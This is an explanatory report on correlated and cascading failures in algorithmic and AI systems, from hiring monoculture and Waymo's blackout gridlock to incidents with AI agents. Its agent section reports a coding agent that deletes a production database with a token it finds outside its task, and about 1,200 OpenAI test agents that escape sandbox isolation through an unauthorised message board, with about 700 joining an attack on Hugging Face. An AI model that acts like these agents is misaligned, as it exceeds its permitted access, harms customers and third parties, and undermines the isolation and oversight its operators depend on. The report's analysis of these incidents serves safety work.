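In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants for 30 jobs, monoculture had some benefits. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because a candidate wanted by one firm could choose among many offers. Monoculture also gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random.

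For employers, accuracy mattered more than variety in this simulation. A single model picked at random gave the worst results of the arrangements that used language models. But using the newest model from each of five companies gave better results than using a random mixture, even though the newest models' errors were more alike.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one shared system that averages their scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this produced slightly better hires than separate algorithms did, and clearly better ones than an ordinary shared algorithm. However, building and maintaining all the component algorithms would cost money, and averaging doesn't remove errors that the algorithms share.

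Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. If a hiring platform underrates someone and recruiters never see that person's profile, the platform gets no evidence of its mistake, like the lender that turns down a reliable borrower. Separate platforms may make different early mistakes, so one may discover a person the others missed. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people who repeatedly chose whichever of two options had looked better so far. They failed to learn which option was better more often when everyone shared the same information than when they were in separate groups.

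Some critics of monoculture, including the philosopher Kathleen Creel, suggest that firms add some randomness to their screening. Suppose the ten employers keep their shared model but each interviews a random 10% of the applicants it rejects. A qualified applicant whom the model wrongly rejects then has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of getting no interviews, instead of 100%. This reduces a qualified applicant's overall risk of being shut out from 20% to about 7%, but employers also interview more unsuitable people.

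Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is worth little to someone who does not get the job, and that fairness may not require giving a chance to people with weaker qualifications. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery for the jobs themselves, but it is less convincing against random interviews. An interview can reveal that the model was wrong about someone's qualifications, which employers can use to correct the model.

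### The Workday lawsuit

An American court is considering whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its recruitment software and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that a rejection in the middle of a weekend night convinced him that no person was reading his applications.

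The rejections alone don't show that the software was at fault. Someone with a 2% chance of success at each job would have a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. An email at 1:30 a.m. suggests automation, but not necessarily a learned model, because a simple rule set by the employer could also trigger one.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. She largely refused to dismiss the amended case on 22 June 2026, but removed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Applicants from outside California can also use California law. They had alleged that the scoring and rejections originated in Workday's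 operations there, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

Workday denies the allegations. It told ITPro that its customers control their own hiring and that its tools assess only qualifications (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). The plaintiffs argue that the tools can still discriminate through indirect signs, such as gaps in employment, which may reflect illness or disability.

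On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that the proposed classes could include millions. Workday argues that the case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them.

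This argument matters for monoculture as well as for the law. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but customers of the same supplier do not always use the same model. If each customer's settings substantially change the results, an applicant may have many fairly independent chances. If the settings make little difference, the plaintiffs have a stronger argument that they all faced the same practice. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

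### A fleet that asked for help all at once

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had a different problem with shared software. Its cars reacted to the same event in the same way, and many needed help from the same group of people.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Many of the cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

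In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company explained what had happened. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its plan is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. The workers could not keep up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

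Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages. Each request may have been sensible on its own, but one power cut put many cars in the same situation at once, so the safeguard failed.

Suppose five remote workers each need one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 300 an hour. On a normal day, cars send 60 requests an hour at random times. Under standard queueing assumptions, only about 0.4% of requests have to wait. Now suppose the traffic lights fail and 200 cars ask for help in the same minute. The workers answer five a minute, so the last car waits about 40 minutes, although 200 requests are well within the team's hourly capacity.

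More generally, if n cars ask for help at once and c workers each take m minutes per request, the last car waits about n × m / c minutes. To answer all 200 cars within two minutes, Waymo would need 100 workers, who would be busy only 1% of the time on a normal day. If the cars could handle 90% of the junctions without asking, the original five workers could answer the remaining 20 requests in four minutes. In this example, reducing requests is much cheaper than hiring enough people for the worst day.

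*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents. Human supervisors, with the help of their tools, should be able to handle everything the agents might do at the busiest moment. A company that plans for average demand can easily miss a shortfall, because its staff will cope well on almost all other days.

Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers may have had to free them in a particular order, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Answering the next request in the queue would not help if that car was stuck behind another. Remote assistance that treats each car separately may therefore clear a jam slowly even when it has enough staff.

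The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. If some cars lost contact with the remote workers, a larger team would not have helped those cars. In its account, Waymo does not mention lost connections or say how many cars stopped, how many requests they sent or how long they waited. The company attributes the gridlock mainly to the number of broken traffic lights, which is plausible because human drivers were also stuck.

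The delays affected emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes text messages that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, sent to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m., he told her that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m., two hours after it told reporters that it was still operating. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that all the locations he had reported were clear. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in groups. It resumed service the next day.

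### What changed afterwards

Waymo said it was sending the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency plans and further training for fire crews and police officers who deal with its cars.

The update addresses the cause of the backlog, and Waymo can correct every car at once because they share software. But the update also removes some of the human checks. How much protection the cars lose depends on how often the remote workers found mistakes. If they found them often, faster crossings could lead to more collisions. Waymo does not report in its account how often the workers had corrected a car.

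Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who called for national rules requiring backup remote staff. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. His proposal is more useful, because an earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, and extra remote staff could not help cars that had lost their connection. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the outage, and the department was also preparing standards for remote drivers.

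Waymo's cars have since blocked traffic in San Francisco for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power while waiting and had to be towed. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars with flat batteries blocked traffic for hours.

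On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The day before, state regulators had barred its cars from California's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

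The fireworks and the flood suggest that preparing for one type of emergency at a time leaves the fleet exposed to the next. They are not evidence that the update for dark traffic lights failed, because neither event tested it. Waymo could reduce the fleet's exposure by limiting how many cars enter an area when conditions get worse, and by making sure cars can get out of the way without remote help. Both measures would work even in an emergency its engineers had not foreseen.

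## AI agents with access to live systems, 2025–2026

When Waymo's cars needed a plan confirmed, they stopped and sent a request to a person. An AI agent with access to a live system may be able to act without confirmation. In April 2026, one such agent deleted a company's working database while trying to fix a different problem.

### From a goal to a chain of actions

An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model for the next request. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a set limit.

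The record includes the model's own earlier statements. If the model writes at step 3 that a database holds only test data, that claim is in the record at step 4, often with nothing to mark it as a guess. Unless a later result contradicts it, the model may treat it as a fact for the rest of the task. In *Looking Forward*, a survey of research problems in agent reliability, Xing and Lin (2025) call such mistakes compounding errors and warn that they can build up without the user noticing.

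A check on an AI agent's work is most useful immediately before an irreversible action. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, has a 2% chance of making a wrong assumption at each, and never reconsiders its assumptions. It will finish about 33% of tasks with at least one wrong assumption. If the last step deletes something, a check just before it that catches nine out of ten runs with a wrong assumption reduces the risk of a deletion based on one to about 3%. The same check after step 5 reduces the risk only to about 27%, because most of the wrong assumptions come later.

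### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

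The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details did not match, and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data.

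The agent's main error was to infer that deleting the volume would affect only staging. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed this and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls the reply a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends treating such details skeptically, since some of them come from the chatbot. A model writes this kind of explanation afterwards, from the record of the task, so it may not reveal what led to the action. The deletion request, which Railway also published, is much better evidence of what the agent did.

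The model also wrote that it had broken its rules. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which change stored versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a database volume is not a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it. A better-worded rule might have made the deletion less likely, but it could not have ruled it out, as a token without permission to delete would have.

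Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane that Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway would have kept the volume for 48 hours if a person had deleted it through the web dashboard. The accounts differ on other points.

| | Crane | Railway |
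|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had narrower access? | No, every token has full access | Yes, tokens for a single workspace or project existed, but customers could easily miss them |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway stored them in the same volume, so they were deleted too | They looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
| Could Railway recover the data? | After more than 30 hours, it could not say | Yes, it recovered the database |

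Crane wrote his account before the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his 27 April announcement that the data was back, apparently in full. He was therefore wrong that the newest usable backup was three months old, but his belief was reasonable at the time because Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway presumably knows what tokens it offered, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest route gave customers more access than they needed. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the public account of their part comes mainly from Crane.

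The failure harmed car rental firms that had never used the agent. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

A similar accident had happened at Railway eleven days earlier, apparently without an agent. In the support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer described trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one through the same API. A Railway employee explained in a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The missing safeguard was therefore dangerous for people too. However, that customer meant to delete a volume from a production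 service and chose the wrong one, whereas at PocketOS nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent went from a test environment to live data on its own.

Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, so only barriers already in place could have helped. Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead extended the 48-hour undo window to the API, a change it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The window helps even if the owner approves a deletion by mistake, but the service can go down until someone restores the volume. An undo window also can't help with actions such as sending private data to a stranger. For those, a narrower permission or a confirmation is the better barrier.

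### Was Amazon's outage a user error?

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), affected Cost Explorer in mainland China. Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* attributed the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

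Amazon replied that the cause was user error in setting a role's access, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. They said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. They also described an earlier disruption involving another AI tool. Amazon said the earlier disruption had not affected any customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false".

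Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that Amazon is protecting the reputation of its AI at the expense of its engineers. He notes that Amazon does not usually publish rebuttals after routine outages. This may be evidence of Amazon's motives, but not of the cause. He also describes a later case on Amazon's shopping site, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from outdated documents. Amazon classified the cause as unrelated to AI, but if a company counts only the last human action, it will classify almost any accident with an AI tool as human error.

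The access settings explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Knowing what the engineer asked for would settle much of the dispute. If the engineer asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, Amazon is right, because an ordinary script would have done the same. If the engineer asked only for a repair and Kiro chose to delete the environment, that choice was also a cause. It also matters whether Kiro displayed its plan and the engineer approved it, or whether the broad permissions let Kiro proceed without asking. Amazon's internal report on the outage should answer at least some of these questions.

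Amazon also says more generally that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. One outage isn't enough evidence to test this claim. If engineers wrongly delete an environment in one change out of 10,000 and agents do so in two, a study using the usual statistical standards would need records of roughly 235,000 changes by each group to detect the difference reliably. It would also have to compare changes of similar difficulty. A company of Amazon's size might well have enough records, but its statements contain no such figures.

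On the published evidence, both readings are probably partly right. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro chose the deletion, while the newspaper's sources do not dispute that the permissions were too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, a sensible precaution under either reading.

### Isolated agents that came into contact

PocketOS and Kiro each involved a single agent. Companies also run hundreds of agents at once, especially in tests, and put each one in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the others and from outside systems. This isolation limits the damage if one agent fails and lets testers treat each run as an independent result.

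That separation failed at OpenAI in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. More than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. About 700 of the 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

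Contact between agents can turn a rare fault in one agent into a common fault in the group, even if the individual agents are no more capable or harmful than before. If each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering a harmful course of action, about one will discover it on average, and there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. If agents can pass it on, a single discovery may spread to all 1,200.

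Contact and a shared model probably both led so many agents to join. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same message, so the incident combined two of the earlier patterns: a shared component and a path along which problems could spread. The investigators did not repeat the test with a mixture of models, so how much each factor contributed is unknown.

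OpenAI was slow to connect the events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents, and that OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI began investigating a breach of its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident, 12 days after the first message on the board and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

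The separation had been lost before then. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Someone who noticed and acted on this at the time could have restored the separation about two months before the attack.

The known damage at Hugging Face was limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appear from their names to be connected with the tests. The agents also read some operational records of searches. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that also escaped the lab and spread across the early internet in 1988.

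OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's response, which includes network and access protections for all its research systems, tighter confinement of running programs, regular automated security tests, more monitoring and a centralised process for handling incidents. The first two measures address separation directly, and the last should help staff connect related events sooner. OpenAI also says its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, its internal research had weaker oversight than its released products, even though researchers are the first to run new models.

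The evidence for the scale of the incident is stronger than the evidence for the remedies. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for the data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt adds that their scope did not include the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI also had outside security advisers, including CrowdStrike, according to its incident page (OpenAI, 2026), but the public assessment of the remedies is OpenAI's own.

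### How one error becomes a consensus

Developers often connect agents deliberately, for example by having one collect facts, a second write a report and a third check it. An error can then spread through the material the agents share, even if nobody intends harm and no security barrier is breached.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes a way to measure how a false claim spreads through a group of agents. The method starts with an "atomic falsehood", the smallest single claim that is wrong by the standard of the task. The claim may be false in itself, or an agent may attribute it to a document or log that does not support it. Other agents adopt the claim when they reuse the text that contains it. S(t) measures how far the claim has spread at round t. The group reaches false consensus if S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. The duration requirement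 excludes errors that the agents adopt briefly and then drop.

In a simple invented model of how a false claim could spread, 10 percent of a large group of agents hold the claim at the start. In each round, every agent that does not hold it adopts it with a probability equal to half the share of agents that do.

| Round | Share of agents holding the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 4 | 39% |
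| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 84% |

The claim passes the 80% threshold in the eighth round. If each agent that holds the claim also checks it against the original source, with a 20% chance per round of dropping it, the claim levels off at 60%, below the threshold. If the chance of dropping it is 50% or more, the claim dies out. In this model, the result depends on whether agents correct the error faster than they copy it, much as an epidemic depends on how quickly people recover. Real agents will not follow such a simple rule, and the rates would have to come from experiments.

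*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two routes to false consensus. In the structural route, agents make the same mistake independently because they share a base model, training or instructions. In the dynamic route, they start with different answers and shift towards what appears to be the others' answer. The framework cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that an agent's confidence in its first answer is strongly related to whether it later conforms.

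The two routes need different remedies. If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single agent. Hiding the agents' answers from one another until they have all voted would help against conformity, but not against shared errors. Using different models may help with shared errors, though less than one might hope, since Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer.

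The same problems can affect a language model that developers add as a checker. Xing and Lin recommend checkpoints between the parts of a system, so that no agent relies on another's output until that output has passed a test. They also propose checking conclusions by different, independent mechanisms. Independence is essential because a second agent that reads the same faulty summary can only repeat the error or guess that something is wrong, while a program that looks up the original record can find the error.

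### Error messages turned into news

Agents can also turn an ordinary software fault into a falsehood. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 silent failures that occurred between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in a personal assistant system that he built and runs. The system sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and uses language models from eight providers. The study follows this one system in daily use, whereas MAST, a taxonomy of agent failures, was drawn from recorded test runs.

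In one case, a nightly job collected themes from about 290 notes. One malformed character cut a request short, so the server returned an error. A logging fault then saved the error messages where the model's themes were supposed to go. A second model call looked for patterns in the stored material, found many errors, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a normal daily digest. There was no such crisis, and the digest was unrelated to the real attack in July.

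Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The user receives a fluent report that makes the system appear to be working, whereas a crash produces no output and most silent failures leave something out. He describes three other cases.

| What went wrong | What the user received |
|---|---|
| The system saved an automatic alert in the chat history | Instructions to give a system program full access to the disk, in reply to an unrelated question |
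| A job added a list of research papers to the model's input without labelling its purpose | News that the user's own project had released a new version |
| A model call failed, and a backup script used leftover headings instead | A weekly review that the system recorded as successful |

In the first two of these cases and the invented crisis, the model continued coherently from the text it received, as language models usually do. Wu therefore attributes the fault to the system that supplied the text. The most important repair to the nightly job was a single instruction that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel. He also labels the source of information, removes alerts from conversations and tells the models not to invent facts, though he treats that last instruction as a final layer of defence.

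Wu says this class of failure is specific to systems with language models. His last example weakens that claim, because an ordinary script produced the false review. Conventional software can also report success when it has failed, but a language model can invent a detailed explanation that nobody wrote in advance.

The 22 failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, the operating system was blocking backups to an external drive. It also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which his system recorded as normal. The software had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, and all of them kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or did not arrive.

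Those figures describe one system on one computer, with an unusually attentive owner. Wu included only failures that had escaped the automatic checks, so the study can't show how many faults the checks caught. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude had also helped build the system, co-written the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The AI drafting is a particular concern because the study is about how language models turn faulty material into convincing stories. Wu discloses all this and has published the incident reports and the code, so other researchers can check the paper against them.

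## How learned systems fail differently from conventional software

Wu's assistant passed thousands of automated tests while it was sending him false reports, but Microsoft's customers noticed at once that their email had stopped. This difference comes partly from how people build and check learned systems and conventional software. The table describes typical cases, though most real products contain both kinds of component.

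| | Conventional software | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | A written rule usually settles whether one output is right | Developers accept some rate of errors, so one wrong output may not be a failure |
| Where the fault is | Usually in a particular piece of code, a setting or a machine | Possibly in the training data, the live data, the fitted model or the code around it |
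| Whether engineers can reproduce it | Usually, with the same input and conditions | Less reliably, especially with language models |
| What tests show | That the tested cases work | An average score on a sample of examples |
| How people notice it | Often through a crash or an error message | Often through complaints about quality |
| Whether rollback restores the earlier state | Usually, if engineers kept the old code | Only partly, if the data or the world has changed |

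*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) gives the example of a translation service whose developers might require an answer within a second and a correct translation 99% of the time. A missing answer breaks the time requirement, but a single wrong translation doesn't break the accuracy requirement, which allows one mistake in 100. Checking 100 translations is also weak evidence of whether the service meets the accuracy requirement. If accuracy has fallen to 98%, which doubles the number of mistakes, a reviewer will still find at most one mistake about 40% of the time. If accuracy is still 99%, the reviewer will find two or more about 26% of the time.

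Faults are harder to locate because different faults can look the same. Huyen warns that much of what looks like drift in monitoring comes from internal errors, such as a bug in the data pipeline or the wrong version of a model. The technical head of one monitoring company estimated the share at 80%. An engineer who mistakes a pipeline bug for drift may retrain the model on the faulty data and build the error into the next version.

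Reproducibility separates learned systems from conventional software less sharply than *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* suggests. In that paper, Murphy and Underwood treat it as a central difference because conventional software is at least supposed to give the same result every time. But a credit-scoring model normally gives the same applicant the same score, and Microsoft's lock contention, a conventional software failure, appeared only under a particular load on particular machines. The contrast fits language models better, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Their providers can also change the model or its instructions without changing its name, so, as Murphy and Underwood point out, the "GPT-4o" that answers a question at 16:18 may not be the same system two hours later.

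Tests of language models can even penalise an improvement. In another of Murphy and Underwood's examples, the test question is how many legs humans have, and the expected answer is "Two". A newer model's answer, that most people have two but some have one or none, counts as an error. Staged rollouts are less informative too, because a decline in quality may not show up until after the rollout ends. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of machine-learning practitioners did not monitor how well their models performed in use.

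How people notice a fault depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. At Cloudflare, the same bad file crashed one proxy and made another return a score of zero without reporting an error.

Rollback works well when the model itself is at fault and the company has kept the old one, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o. But restoring an old model doesn't undo a change in the data it receives, and if the new model's decisions have already affected the records, the next round of training will still use those records. Murphy and Underwood add that engineers may not know whether to revert the model, the data or the program that runs the model. If there is no good version to return to, they may have to train a new one, which can take months and cost millions of dollars for a large model.

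### Why changing one input affects the others

Engineers keep large programs manageable by dividing them into parts they can change separately. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that machine learning weakens these divisions. A model combines its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much the model relies on the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle also applies to training settings and the choice of data.

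Imagine a model that predicts delivery times from two features, the estimates of route planners A and B. Both planners are right on average, and their errors are independent. The model's prediction is

w₁ × A's estimate + w₂ × B's estimate

where w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1. The prediction is most accurate when each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of that planner's typical error. Suppose the company behind planner A then halves its errors, and the delivery firm retrains its model.

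| | A's typical error | B's typical error | Weight on A | Weight on B | Model's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.1 minutes |
| After | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.5 minutes |

The weight on B has fallen by more than half, although nobody changed B. The retrained model is more accurate but depends more on A. If a fault makes A's estimates 30 minutes too long, the retrained model's predictions will be 24 minutes too long, compared with 15 for the old model. An earlier test of how well the system copes with a fault in A is therefore out of date.

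Correcting an input can also make predictions worse. Suppose A had always been 10 minutes too low, and the original model had learned to add five minutes to compensate. If A's owner fixes the error without telling anyone, every prediction becomes five minutes too long until the delivery firm retrains the model. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of each input until engineers have tested the new version. But the frozen copy goes out of date, which would be a serious drawback for a system like Cloudflare's bot detection.

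Conventional programs also have hidden dependencies, including the database query that caused Cloudflare's outage. But engineers have long had tools that trace which parts of a program use which others. Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were far less common in 2015.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can do equally well on a test for different reasons. Suppose a delivery firm has records of 1,000 days. On 100 of them, a storm closed the main road and parcels arrived late. On the other 900, there was no storm, the road stayed open and parcels arrived on time. One model predicts delays from road closures and another predicts them from storms. Both are right on all 1,000 days.

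The city then improves its drains, and the road stays open in 60 of the next 100 storms. The model that uses road closures is still always right, but the one that uses storms wrongly predicts a delay on those 60 days, so its accuracy over another 1,000 days falls to 94%. The firm could not have determined which model to choose by scoring them on the original records.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models had very similar scores on ordinary test data, but their results varied much more on "stress tests", such as distorted photographs or eye images from a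 type of camera missing from the training data.

Underspecification is distinct from drift, but it leaves to chance whether a particular model handles drift well. Sculley and colleagues described part of the problem in 2015, noting that when two features are strongly correlated but only one is causal, many learning methods credit both equally or even choose the non-causal one.

An engineer who retrains a model and gets the same test score can't assume that it will behave as before. Two conventional programs can also pass the same tests and differ elsewhere, but a programmer can read their code and see, for example, whether a rule refers to storms or road closures. Nobody can read a large neural network that way. Developers can add stress tests for the conditions they care about, but these help only with changes someone has anticipated.

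### What Google's outages had in common

Recorded outages of learned systems have mostly familiar causes, although these differences suggest that such systems should often fail in unusual ways. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, the chains of programs that prepare data, train models and put them into use. They concluded that most of the outages had less to do with machine learning than with the pipeline being a distributed system, one that runs on many connected machines.

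McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, reports that Papasian and Underwood classified 30% of outages as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". The percentages need not add up to 100 because they classified each outage separately on the two questions. Huyen reports slightly different figures, with 60 of 96 failures having causes not directly related to machine learning and the other 37.5% having causes that were. The sources don't explain the difference, but by either figure, most of the failures were not directly related to machine learning.

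Even 30%, or about 29 of the 96 outages, is a substantial addition. If the other 67 would have happened anyway, machine learning increased the total by 43%. Huyen notes that learned systems need more computing power and can therefore make an ordinary server crash more often, so machine learning may also have contributed to some of those 67.

The review is good evidence about what interrupts a mature pipeline at a company with experienced staff, but weaker evidence about failures that don't cause an outage. If a model gets slightly worse for one group of users and nobody declares an outage, there is probably no record to review. The study also predates the widespread use of large language models.

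### Slower detection and repair at Microsoft

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI services with conventional ones, which the Google review does not do. They collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, and the same number from the company's other cloud services.

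| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from automatic monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to end the harm, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control, based on the averages Chen and colleagues report, although they also give a figure of 1.83, which doesn't match those averages. The difference remained when they compared incidents of similar severity, and when they looked separately at incidents reported by people and by monitors. The larger share of AI incidents reported by people therefore does not fully explain it.

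The main confounder is the age of the services. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other products. New conventional services may also have poor monitoring. Suppose incidents were spread evenly across the AI services, and people reported only 13.7% of those at the finished services. Newness alone could then explain the gap only if people reported about 67% of the incidents at the unfinished ones. That is possible, but Chen and colleagues do not publish the breakdown needed to check it.

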